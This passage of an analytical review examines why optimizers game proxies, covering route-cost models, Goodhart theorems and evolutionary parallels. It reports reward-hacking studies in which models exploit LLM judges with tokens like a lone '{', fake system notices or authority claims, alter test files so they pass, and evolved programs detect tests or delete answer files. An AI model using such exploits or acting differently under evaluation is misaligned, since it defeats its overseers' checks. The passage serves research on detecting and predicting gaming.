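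A more formal version of the fewer-requirements argument uses the fact that dropping a requirement from an optimization problem can't raise the lowest achievable cost. The on-path routes that raise the proxy by a given amount are a subset of all the routes that do so. The cheapest route of all therefore costs at most as much as the cheapest on-path route.

This is certain, but it doesn't establish the cost claim, because the cheapest route of all may be on-path. In the classroom example, a student who wants 20 points on both pieces of work needs 10 hours of study or 13 hours and 20 minutes of gaming. The argument also doesn't show which kind of route is cheaper on average. If on-path routes cost 4, 5 and 6 and off-path routes cost 3, 20 and 30, the cheapest route is off-path, although off-path routes cost more than three times as much on average. The four-route example showed the reverse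 under weak search, when off-path routes were cheaper on average but the cheapest route the optimizer had found was on-path. Discovering another route can never raise the minimum cost, but it can raise the average.

The collected cases also can't settle whether unintended routes are cheaper than intended ones on average. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results, and evolutionary selection would usually have eliminated exploits that cost more than the intended route before anyone noticed them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases from more recent AI systems, but these were also chosen because they were surprising. The word "simpler" is ambiguous as well, since a simple solution may be cheap to carry out, easy for evolution to find, or both.

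Some gaming also requires an extra ability. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researcher tested mutated digital organisms in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than their parents. Some organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop replicating during the test. They needed this ability in addition to whatever made them replicate faster outside the test.

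### Easy tasks and penalties

When a task is easy, honest work often takes the least effort. A pupil who already understands Pythagoras's theorem gains little by memorizing triples. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. The agents gamed the score in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data and 47.9% of runs with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the genuine pattern easier to fit.

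The decline did not appear in one of the three tasks, where each record carried an identifier for its source, such as a user or device. An agent could look up past results for the same source instead of predicting. Prasad and colleagues think this shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score however much data the agents had. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much effort either route took. In experiments, making honest work harder also tends to increase gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports this effect, and Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found it in most of the games they tried.

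The route-cost explanation is therefore more convincing for tasks that are hard for the optimizer. More tasks are easy for a stronger optimizer, which should reduce gaming on any given task. But people tend to give stronger optimizers harder tasks, so gaming across all the tasks they perform may not fall.

Penalties complicate the comparison further. If only the test counts, a student can gain 20 points with 10 hours of study or with 6 hours and 40 minutes of cheating, which saves 3 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 5% and the punishment is as bad as 100 hours of work. The expected penalty is then 5 hours, which raises the total for cheating to 11 hours and 40 minutes, more than studying takes. The fewer-requirements argument still holds when route cost includes penalties, but studying is now the lowest-cost route.

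Some evidence suggests that people take such costs into account. *Rationale and incentives for cheating in the standardised tests* (Ferrer-Esteban, 2017) reports that several studies of Italian schools found the presence of outside controllers to be a significant predictor of cheating. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found a strong response to minor incentives, which suggests that the costs of cheating and of honest work were already close for some teachers.

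A penalty deters only an optimizer whose choices respond to it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people naturally take into account the penalties for doing what their community regards as wrong, and that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same. Without such tools, an AI system may face no penalty for a route that would ruin a person's career. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

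### Whether costs can explain a rise

Even where gaming takes less effort than the intended route, a constant advantage of this kind explains why gaming happens but not why it would increase. If an optimizer can take an unintended route that requires 3 units of effort or an intended route that requires 8, it games from the start. If it becomes twice as capable and both routes require half the effort, it games as much as before.

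The usual reply is that greater capability may change the costs of honest work and gaming by different amounts. Suppose honest work takes 8 units of effort, and gaming takes 3 units plus an expected penalty of 6. The table shows four possibilities.

| Change in the optimizer | Honest route | Off-path route | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 + 6 = 9 | Honest |
| All effort halves | 4 | 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 | Honest |
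| All effort halves, and detection is a third as likely | 4 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | Off-path |
| Only the effort of gaming falls, to 1 | 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Off-path |

In the second row, greater capability makes honesty more attractive because it halves the work but doesn't change the penalty. If the optimizer also gets better at avoiding detection, it switches to gaming. The reply therefore shows that costs could explain a fall in gaming just as well as a rise.

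Relative costs can also shift while the conversion rates stay the same. Suppose that, for the student whose test and homework count equally, homework points beyond the first 20 are worth only a quarter as much. With 10 hours available, the student spends them all studying. With 20 hours, the student spends the second 10 cheating, because each further hour of study would add 1.25 points to the grade and each hour of cheating would add 1.5. The student has not learned a new way to cheat or become better at cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about budgets still holds, since it guarantees that some grading rule will still induce study, not that the old one will. Raising the homework's weight to 75% would be enough here. The recommendation system behaves similarly, since its early gains come partly from spare capacity and its late gains entirely from neglect.

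Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They conjecture that, because honest effort brings diminishing returns, an agent beyond some level of capability gains more by diverting some effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The agent's objective stays the same and only its resources grow. Wang and Huang give a partial argument for this threshold but have not proved it. The argument also rests on their assumption that a fixed evaluation system covers less of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable.

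They do prove a related result about agents that use software tools. They assume that each tool adds one aspect of quality to check, and that a constant share of all pairs of tools each add another. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 20 tools create 210. Evaluators who check five aspects per tool would miss 9% of them with 10 tools and 52% with 20. More tools therefore leave more work that the agent can neglect without lowering its score. How much this matters in practice depends on how many pairs need separate checks, and on whether better tools also make honest work easier. Attributing a rise in gaming to route cost would require estimates of that cost for both intended and unintended routes at more than one level of capability.

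## The view that discovery and payoff multiply

A language model that learns by trial and error has to produce an exploit before training can reward it, and the exploit then has to earn more reward than the model's other answers. On a third view, gaming therefore depends on how often the optimizer tries a route multiplied by how much reward each attempt earns. If either number is close to zero, the optimizer does not adopt the route, however large the other is.

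Suppose a model gives one kind of bogus answer 20 times in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts it half the time. That answer earns 10 rewards. The judge always accepts a second kind of bogus answer, but the model gives it only twice in 1,000 attempts, so it earns 2. Someone who looked only for the judge's worst flaw would focus on the second answer, even though the first earns five times as much reward.

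### Propensity, false-positive rate and exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested this view in the experiment described earlier, in which a small language model learns mathematics from the verdicts of a second model. They measured two quantities before training began. Propensity is how often the starting model produces a given exploitable pattern, such as a lone "{". The judge's false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which it accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure combines them for a training step of 256 answers:

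exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern per step at the start of training. A pattern that makes up 2.13% of answers and gets past the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3.

Before fine-tuning, the model produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting models, so a pattern that was rare in one was common in another. The shares did not depend on how readily the judges accepted a pattern, so the researchers could vary the two factors separately.

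The main experiment had 36 training runs of 300 steps against seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four judges, each on both hard and easy problems, nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no planted exploits. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it successfully had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

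### Which pattern the model exploited first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

The runs without exploitation also suggest that discovery and payoff multiply rather than add. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it adopted an exploit, even when fine-tuning had made some patterns common. The controls paired the most vulnerable judge with a model that almost never produced the patterns, and they showed no exploitation either.

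Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether the model will exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, picked at random from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate alone and 85% for propensity alone. Auditing the judge therefore helps predict whether a model will exploit a flaw, but it is less useful for predicting which of several flaws the model will exploit first.

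A judge's overall accuracy is a much worse guide. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an earlier study of automated graders and the source of most of the patterns, similarly reports that graders built from language models were more accurate than fixed rules on existing answers but easier to game during training.

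The 12 runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each from its own starting model with only two planted patterns. In each of these runs, the two factors favored different patterns. The planted answers made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows one run for each pair of patterns.

| Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
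|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Both runs in each pair had the same winner. Exposure, recorded before training, correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, while propensity did so in four and the false-positive rate in two. The claim that a proof exists lost when it was much rarer than the other pattern and won when it was only slightly rarer.

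These results do not show that the two factors count exactly equally. In the main runs, scores that weighted propensity from about half to 1.7 times as heavily as the false-positive rate (on a logarithmic scale) also predicted every winner. Propensity is harder to measure outside an experiment like this one, where the researchers planted the patterns and knew what to count. EleutherAI, a research group that tries to predict gaming from a model's starting rate of exploits, notes that many different texts can produce the same exploit. A sample may miss the most likely of these texts and greatly underestimate the rate.

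### Why early rewards decide

For each problem the model writes eight answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The effect on a pattern depends on how often it turns up and how far it beats the average. The simplest case is a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions, as analysed by Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. The learner has a preference score for each action, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Under a standard training method, the score of action a changes in each round by

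η × π(a) × [u(a) − ū],

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the action's current probability, u(a) is its payoff and ū is the average payoff. An action that the learner takes 1% of the time gains preference a tenth as fast as an equally rewarding one that it takes 10% of the time.

The process reinforces itself, because a rewarded action becomes more probable and is then rewarded more often. While an action is rare, its probability p grows at a rate roughly proportional to p² times its advantage over the average. The time it takes to become common is then roughly proportional to 1/(starting probability × advantage), so halving either one doubles the wait.

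A language model is more complicated than this, but it behaved much as predicted. The number of steps before the first exploit took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. By then, each exploited pattern had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. The pattern with the highest exposure accumulates these soonest, and as it spreads it crowds out the others.

A model's propensity to cheat matters even when every successful exploit earns the same reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle and a program that tests the solution. A model can solve the puzzle or alter the files so that the test passes, and either earns the full reward. Two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating,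 and then trained them with the same reinforcement learning. Two of the six cheated 80–90% of the time at their peak, but one Llama model with 8 billion parameters still hardly cheated.

In a further test with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Cheating began later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share, so its initial tendency to cheat affected only how soon the cheating began.

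### Payoff and the honest alternative

The false-positive rate measures payoff per attempt, so it covers only one of the four parts of route cost, the risk of failure. It leaves out effort and time. A lone brace takes far less work than a page of algebra, but both earn the same reward, and training doesn't penalize the extra work. The experiment also had no penalty for detected exploits. It therefore can't show whether gaming takes less effort than honest work, or how far a penalty would offset a high false-positive rate.

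The false-positive rate also doesn't account for the reward from honest work, which mattered a great deal. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. An exposure of 1.92 was enough for exploitation on those problems, while patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 led to none on easy problems, which the model solved about 76% of the time.

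Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. A brace that is accepted 63% of the time therefore does far better than the average answer on hard problems but no better on easy ones, where training should do little to reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that multiplies propensity by the pattern's advantage over the average answer. It selected the same top patterns as exposure and was slightly better at separating exploited from unexploited patterns. An exploit has to earn more reward than the honest alternative, so the second factor is closer to the comparison in the cost claim than the false-positive rate suggests.

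One of the failed predictions fits this explanation. In four extra runs, the researchers blocked one pattern to see which the model would exploit instead, and exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice. The judge accepted answers with that notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. Blocking the previously dominant pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, so blocking one pattern had little effect when others had similar exposures.

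Exposure predicts the first exploit but not always the lasting one. In four of the six runs with two planted patterns, the model first exploited the more common pattern, which had the lower false-positive rate and therefore the lower payoff. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. Once the first exploit appears in most answers, the average payoff rises close to that exploit's payoff, and only a pattern with a higher payoff can become more common. In the remaining run, the higher-payoff pattern had disappeared from the model's answers, so training could not reinforce it.

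### Mutation and selection

Evolutionary biologists reached a similar product much earlier. *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001) showed that when useful variants still have to arise by mutation, the ones that arise more often have an advantage, even when selection is strong. The traditional view was that selection alone sets the direction of evolution because mutation rates are too small to oppose it, but the paper showed that this argument assumes the useful variants are already present in the population.

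Suppose a population can adapt through either of two mutations, j and k. Mutation j occurs at rate uⱼ in each of N individuals, so about N·uⱼ copies arise per generation. Most new mutations die out by chance, even beneficial ones. The probability that one spreads through the whole population is about 2s, where s is its selective advantage. If mutations are so rare that each spreads or disappears before the next arrives, the odds of j spreading first are

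Pⱼ/Pₖ = (N·uⱼ × 2sⱼ)/(N·uₖ × 2sₖ) = (uⱼ/uₖ) × (sⱼ/sₖ).

A mutation that occurs 16 times as often as another but is half as advantageous therefore wins 8 times as often. Stoltzfus (2018) simulated this process in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* and found that making selection 200 times stronger on both mutations left the odds unchanged, since only the ratios matter. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky (2009) call the principle "first come, first served" in *Climbing Mount Probable*. The mutation rate corresponds to propensity, and selective advantage corresponds to an exploit's payoff relative to the average answer.

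Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, tested the first factor on real genetic changes. They collected 713 adaptive changes in yeast, 602 in the bacterium *E. coli* and 4,413 in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and compared them with separate estimates of how often each type of mutation occurs. Their model assumes that the number of adaptive changes of a given type is proportional to its mutation rate raised to the power β. If β is 0, mutation rates have no influence, and if it is 1, a mutation that arises twice as often appears twice as often among the adaptive changes. The estimates of β were 1.05 for yeast, 0.98 for *E. coli* and 0.85 for the tuberculosis bacterium, all clearly different from 0 but not from 1.

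The test supports a proportional effect of mutation, but it did not test the whole product because it left out the selective advantage of each change. The predicted frequencies of specific types of change had a correlation with the observed frequencies of 0.68 for yeast but only 0.16 for tuberculosis, where few mutations confer resistance to a given antibiotic. Some of the yeast and *E. coli* changes were probably not adaptive, but the influence of mutation remained clear when the researchers removed up to 40% of the cases to allow for this.

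Other experiments measured both factors or changed one directly. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, a 2023 review by Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, describes bacteria that evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The measured mutations' rates differed by a factor of 30, but their probabilities of spreading differed by only about a factor of two. The two most frequent outcomes had middling fitness. The review also describes a bacterial strain that regained the ability to move, more than 95% of the time by the same single mutation. When researchers altered nearby DNA to make that mutation less frequent, without changing the protein, recovery no longer depended on it. When they created the same mutation-prone site in another strain, that strain's recovery came to depend on mutation at that site.

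### When variants are abundant

The product no longer predicts which variant will win once both are common enough to compete directly. In Stoltzfus's simulations, mutation bias had almost no effect if each variant made up 0.5% of the population at the start. One variant had a selective advantage of 2% and the other 1%. The fitter variant was only twice as likely to spread once it appeared if the two arose one at a time, but it nearly always won if both were present from the start. Its frequency relative to the other variant grows by about 1% per generation, so it can make up a tenfold deficit in around 230 generations.

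Stoltzfus compares the two situations to restaurants. A customer at a sushi conveyor who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon if five salmon dishes pass for every tuna. At a buffet, a customer who prefers cherry pie takes it even if there are five apple pies beside it. Evolution becomes more like the buffet when mutations are more frequent or the population is larger. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, β fell from about 1 to about 0 as the supply of mutations grew.

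The same transition occurs in best-of-n sampling. When there are few draws, doubling their number nearly doubles the chance of finding a rare exploit. Once the exploit is almost certain to appear, more draws barely raise that chance, and whether the system returns the exploit depends on its score. How easily an optimizer can find a route matters most when search is narrow. If stronger search makes most routes easy to find, payoff should explain more of the optimizer's choice among them.

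Reinforcement learning doesn't shift towards a higher-reward option as easily as selection does. Under selection, a rare variant grows in proportion to its share of the population. In the simple learner that Hennes and colleagues describe, a rare action's probability grows in proportion to the square of that probability, so an action that starts out rare has much more trouble catching up.

### Optimizers that plan

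Stoltzfus illustrates evolution with a blind robot that climbs a mountain by groping for holds. If it reaches to the left more often than to the right, it climbs up and to the left. Stoltzfus uses a robot rather than a human climber, who would survey the mountain and choose a path first, because evolution has no foresight.

An optimizer that plans can think of a route, estimate its cost and take it without ever having been rewarded for doing so. The teachers in Chicago did not need to change answer sheets by accident to learn that this would raise scores. For such an optimizer, whether a route is in the found set matters, but how often the optimizer has tried it matters much less. The odds also stop following the ratio of payoffs. In the four-route example, the optimizer that knows an honest route with a cost of 8 and an off-path route with a cost of 3 takes the off-path route every time.

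Planning also makes discovery depend on payoff. A person with a large bonus at stake may look for loopholes on purpose, whereas mutations do not become more frequent because they would be useful. Discovery and payoff can become linked even without planning. According to *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025), beneficial mutations run out fastest among the types that occur most often, so the useful ones that remain tend to belong to rarer types.

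For a planner, the share of cases in which it games the proxy is still a product of two rates. These are its discovery rate (how often it finds an off-path route) and its use rate (how often it takes such a route once it has found one). This product is less informative than exposure because it is true by definition, whereas exposure made predictions that could have failed. It also doesn't determine how to divide a rise in gaming between the two rates when both have changed.

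The model in the loophole experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and its exploits were short fixed phrases, so it had little to plan. A larger model that reasons before it answers can compare several routes within a single attempt and pick the one with the highest predicted reward. Exposure would probably predict such a model's behavior less well, especially if the model found exploits that no one had thought to count. Lyu and colleagues did not test a model of this kind.

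## Whether finding more routes favours the unintended ones

In the four-route example, finding one new route was enough to turn an honest optimizer into a gaming one. A stronger search would usually find many new routes, though, and some would be better ways of doing honest work. Comparing the average costs of off-path and honest routes is a poor way to predict whether the optimizer will game the proxy. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

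### A model of the cheapest route

An optimizer finds n_on on-path routes and n_off off-path routes. Each route raises the proxy by the same amount and has a random cost, and the optimizer takes the cheapest one it has found. One route in five is off-path, however many it finds. (If wider search raised that share, this alone would raise gaming.)

Suppose first that costs are exponential. The chance that a route costs more than c is then e^(−rc), where r is one over the mean cost. All the off-path routes together cost more than c with probability e^(−n_off·r_off·c), so the cheapest of them also has an exponential cost, with n_off·r_off in place of r. The optimizer games if the cheapest off-path route costs c and every on-path route costs more. Adding up over all values of c gives

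P(off-path) = ∫ n_off·r_off·e^(−n_off·r_off·c) × e^(−n_on·r_on·c) dc = n_off·r_off / (n_off·r_off + n_on·r_on).

With 8 on-path routes of mean cost 10 and 2 off-path routes of mean cost 5, the chance that the cheapest route is off-path is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 1/3. If the optimizer finds ten times as many routes of each kind, 0.4 and 0.8 both grow tenfold and the chance is still 1/3. The average cost of the cheapest route falls from 0.83 to 0.083, so the wider search is well worth having. But it causes no extra gaming, even though off-path routes cost half as much on average.

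### Minimum costs

Honest work usually has a minimum cost, since even the best teacher needs some time to explain a theorem. Suppose an on-path route costs 4 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 6, so its average cost is still 10. Off-path routes have no minimum cost, but their costs are now higher on average, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 12.

With 8 on-path and 2 off-path routes, the chance that at least one off-path route costs less than 4 is 1 − e^(−2×4/12), or 49%. The optimizer then always games the proxy, because every on-path route costs at least 4. In the other 51% of cases, every route costs more than 4. When an exponential cost exceeds 4, the excess has the same mean as the original cost, so the formula applies again to the excesses and gives a one in nine chance of gaming. Overall, the optimizer games the proxy 54% of the time. With 80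 on-path and 20 off-path routes, at least one off-path route almost always costs less than 4, and the optimizer games the proxy 99.9% of the time.

The result reverses when gaming has a minimum cost and honest work does not. Suppose an off-path route costs 1 plus an exponential amount with a mean of 4, perhaps because every trick carries some risk, while on-path costs are exponential with a mean of 10. Off-path routes still cost half as much on average. But the chance that at least one on-path route costs less than 1 is 55% with 8 such routes and nearly 100% with 80, so gaming falls from 17% to about 0.01%.

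The table gives the share of cases in which the optimizer games.

| Routes found | No minimum cost | Honest work costs at least 4 | Gaming costs at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 36% | 26% |
| 10 | 33% | 54% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 77% | 8% |
| 50 | 33% | 97% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 33% | 99.9% | 0.01% |

Whether gaming rises with search depends on which kind of route has the lowest-cost extremes. A lower average cost for unintended routes is neither necessary nor sufficient. Averages matter more when search is narrow. If the optimizer in the last column knew only one route of each kind, it would game 65% of the time.

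A strict minimum isn't essential to the argument. Linn and Lawley (2021), in *Extreme hitting probabilities for diffusion*, study particles that wander at random until they reach one of several targets. Arrival time plays the part of cost, and the target plays the part of the kind of route. Let F(t) be the chance that a single particle has reached any target by time t, and F_k(t) the chance that it has reached target k. The first of N particles to arrive then reaches target k with probability

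N ∫ (1 − F(t))^(N−1) dF_k(t).

When N is large, (1 − F(t))^(N−1) is close to zero except at the earliest times, so only the fastest arrivals matter. Suppose the particles start 40% of the way along a line between two targets. A single particle reaches the farther target first 40% of the time. Under Linn and Lawley's approximation, the first of 100 particles to reach either target reaches the farther one about 3% of the time, and the first of 1,000 does so 0.2% of the time. If the searchers can make very long jumps, however, farther targets keep a positive chance of being reached first no matter how many searchers there are, according to *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024). Similarly, gaming stays at one third when neither kind of route has a minimum cost.

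### Heavy-tailed errors

Theorems on Goodhart's law also depend on extreme values, but of scores instead of costs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They study how G changes among options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. As in best-of-n sampling, a high score corresponds to a low cost, and an option that wins because of a large error corresponds to an off-path route, although here every score combines goal and error.

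The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the goal value G lies between 0 and 1, and an option passes if G plus its error is at least 10. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one with G = 0 needs at least 10. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so nearly every option that passes has a high G. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, the first is only 1.4 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, the two are almost equally likely to pass, so the goal hardly affects which options do. Distributions like this, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential, are called heavy-tailed.

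For exponential errors with a mean of 1, the ratio is about 2.7 at any high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal value levels off with these errors. With heavy-tailed power-law errors, it first rises and then falls back to the average of all options. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show a similar division for any goal with an upper limit. They also show that when errors are normally distributed, selection can push the goal towards its maximum.

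When the goal has no upper limit, its tail matters as well as the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and error both follow power laws, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes if the goal has the heavier tail, and misleading if the error does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that selection eventually achieves nothing under three main conditions: the error is independent of the goal, it is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and the goal has a much lighter tail.

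That paper also has a theorem that doesn't assume independence. During training, developers often penalize a model for KL divergence from its starting behaviour. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the frequency of rewards above a million from one in 10^18 to one in 1,000. Its average reward would exceed 1,000 at a divergence of only about 0.03, whereas raising the average to 1,000 under a standard normal distribution would need a divergence of 500,000. Heavy-tailed errors therefore let an optimizer game the reward this way with little divergence penalty. By contrast, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average reward from best-of-n sampling grows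 no faster than a power of log n when tails are lighter than a power law.

### When errors depend on the goal

If a proxy's errors are independent of true quality, selecting on the proxy can yield less than expected but can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option always needs a smaller error to score high enough to be selected. Real errors are probably not independent of quality. A reward model may make its largest mistakes on bad answers, just as easy tricks may be most common where honest work is hard.

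Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the version closest to the route model, because it keeps the two kinds of answer separate. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. When the system draws only two answers, the means decide whether selection helps. When it draws very many, the kind with the larger standard deviation wins. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first improves and then falls towards zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

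n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and the means by 1, the reversal comes at about 7 draws. If the means differ by 2, it comes at about 3,000, so a better average delays the reversal a great deal but doesn't prevent it. Wider search leads to failure here because one kind of answer has higher extremes, even though all the scores are light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two families of distributions. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average goal of options above a high threshold m is then about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the coefficient of m positive, so the average goal rises with m. Without this assumption, the coefficient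 can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the average goal is about −0.25m, so it falls as the threshold rises.

In their second family, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. A lighter tail then lowers the average goal further, because it makes a large error even stronger evidence of a poor option. If the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal falls from 1 to about 0.01 with one tail and to about 0.001 with a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence between the error and the goal can have an even worse effect. They construct errors that average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, yet selection drives the goal down without limit because the worst options have the heaviest tails.

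It is unclear which of these situations is typical in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong selection. The most likely explanation, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is that errors depend on true quality, but OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per prompt and found few failures at the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. But 32 answers are too few to show much about the top 1% of scores. In their simulations, quality did not decline within 512 draws for one heavy-tailed error, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

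A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a measure can correlate well with the true goal and still select a poor option. They compared 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how far past content shapes what users want. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the version it ranked highest had a true score of 986, while the best available had 56,539.

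### Exhaustive search

Once the optimizer has found every route, its choice depends only on their costs. Full searches are rare because there are usually too many possibilities, but researchers have done them for some language models. A translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and developers use that probability as a proxy for quality. The system normally looks for a probable translation with beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most promising beginnings.

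Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. A translation can only become less probable as it gets longer, so their search could rule out every translation whose beginning was already less probable than the best complete translation so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 for beam search with a beam of ten to 2.1 for the most probable translations. Beam search had missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, and those misses had kept its translations usable.

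Exhaustive search did no harm when the ranking was better. On the roughly half of the sentences for which longer searches were practical, it scored 27.2 with the original ranking and 36.4 when Stahlberg and Byrne divided each translation's score by its length. It reached 37.9 when they limited it to translations of the same length as the human one. Beam search scored 37.0 on the same sentences.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the exercise with LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found that the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts. Two versions trained to follow instructions had rates of 16% and 7.7%. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could behave like this if its training data contained a little noise. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations and the noise consists of 10 bad outputs, a good translation remains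 the most probable as long as noise makes up less than a third of the data. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, each so improbable that one of the 10 bad outputs would be the most probable even if noise made up only one example in a trillion.

They also give an example in which exhaustive search helps. A model writes 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, so only about one sampled story in 38,000 is free of mistakes. But the mistakes spread probability over a vast number of misspelt versions, so each clean story is more probable than any misspelt one, and an exhaustive search for the most probable story returns a clean one. This reverses the abstract example, where nearly every sample is good but the search returns a bad one.

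### Shared costs, search costs and reluctance

The route model treats costs as independent, but one weakness often lowers the cost of many tricks at once. For example, if an inspector never visits, every form of cheating carries less risk. Suppose honest work costs at least 4, as in the table's third column, but all off-path routes share a single random cost with a mean of 12. Finding more off-path routes then doesn't improve the optimizer's chance of getting a low-cost one, while finding more honest routes still improves its chance of a low-cost honest one. With ten times as many routes, gaming falls from 33% to 29%, whereas it rose to 99.9% when costs were independent.

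The model also assigns no cost to search. With independent costs and the same minimum for honest work, going from 10 routes to 100 lowers the average cost of the least costly route from about 3.3 to 0.6. Examining the other 90 routes is worthwhile only if each one adds less than 0.03 in search costs. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) observed the effect of search time in Prophet, a program that repairs software by trying changes until one passes all the tests. Many changes pass the tests without fixing the fault, which makes them off-path. The table covers the faults for which the changes Prophet could try included a correct repair.

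| Search space | Faults with a correct repair | Correct repair found first | Incorrect repair found first | Nothing found in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
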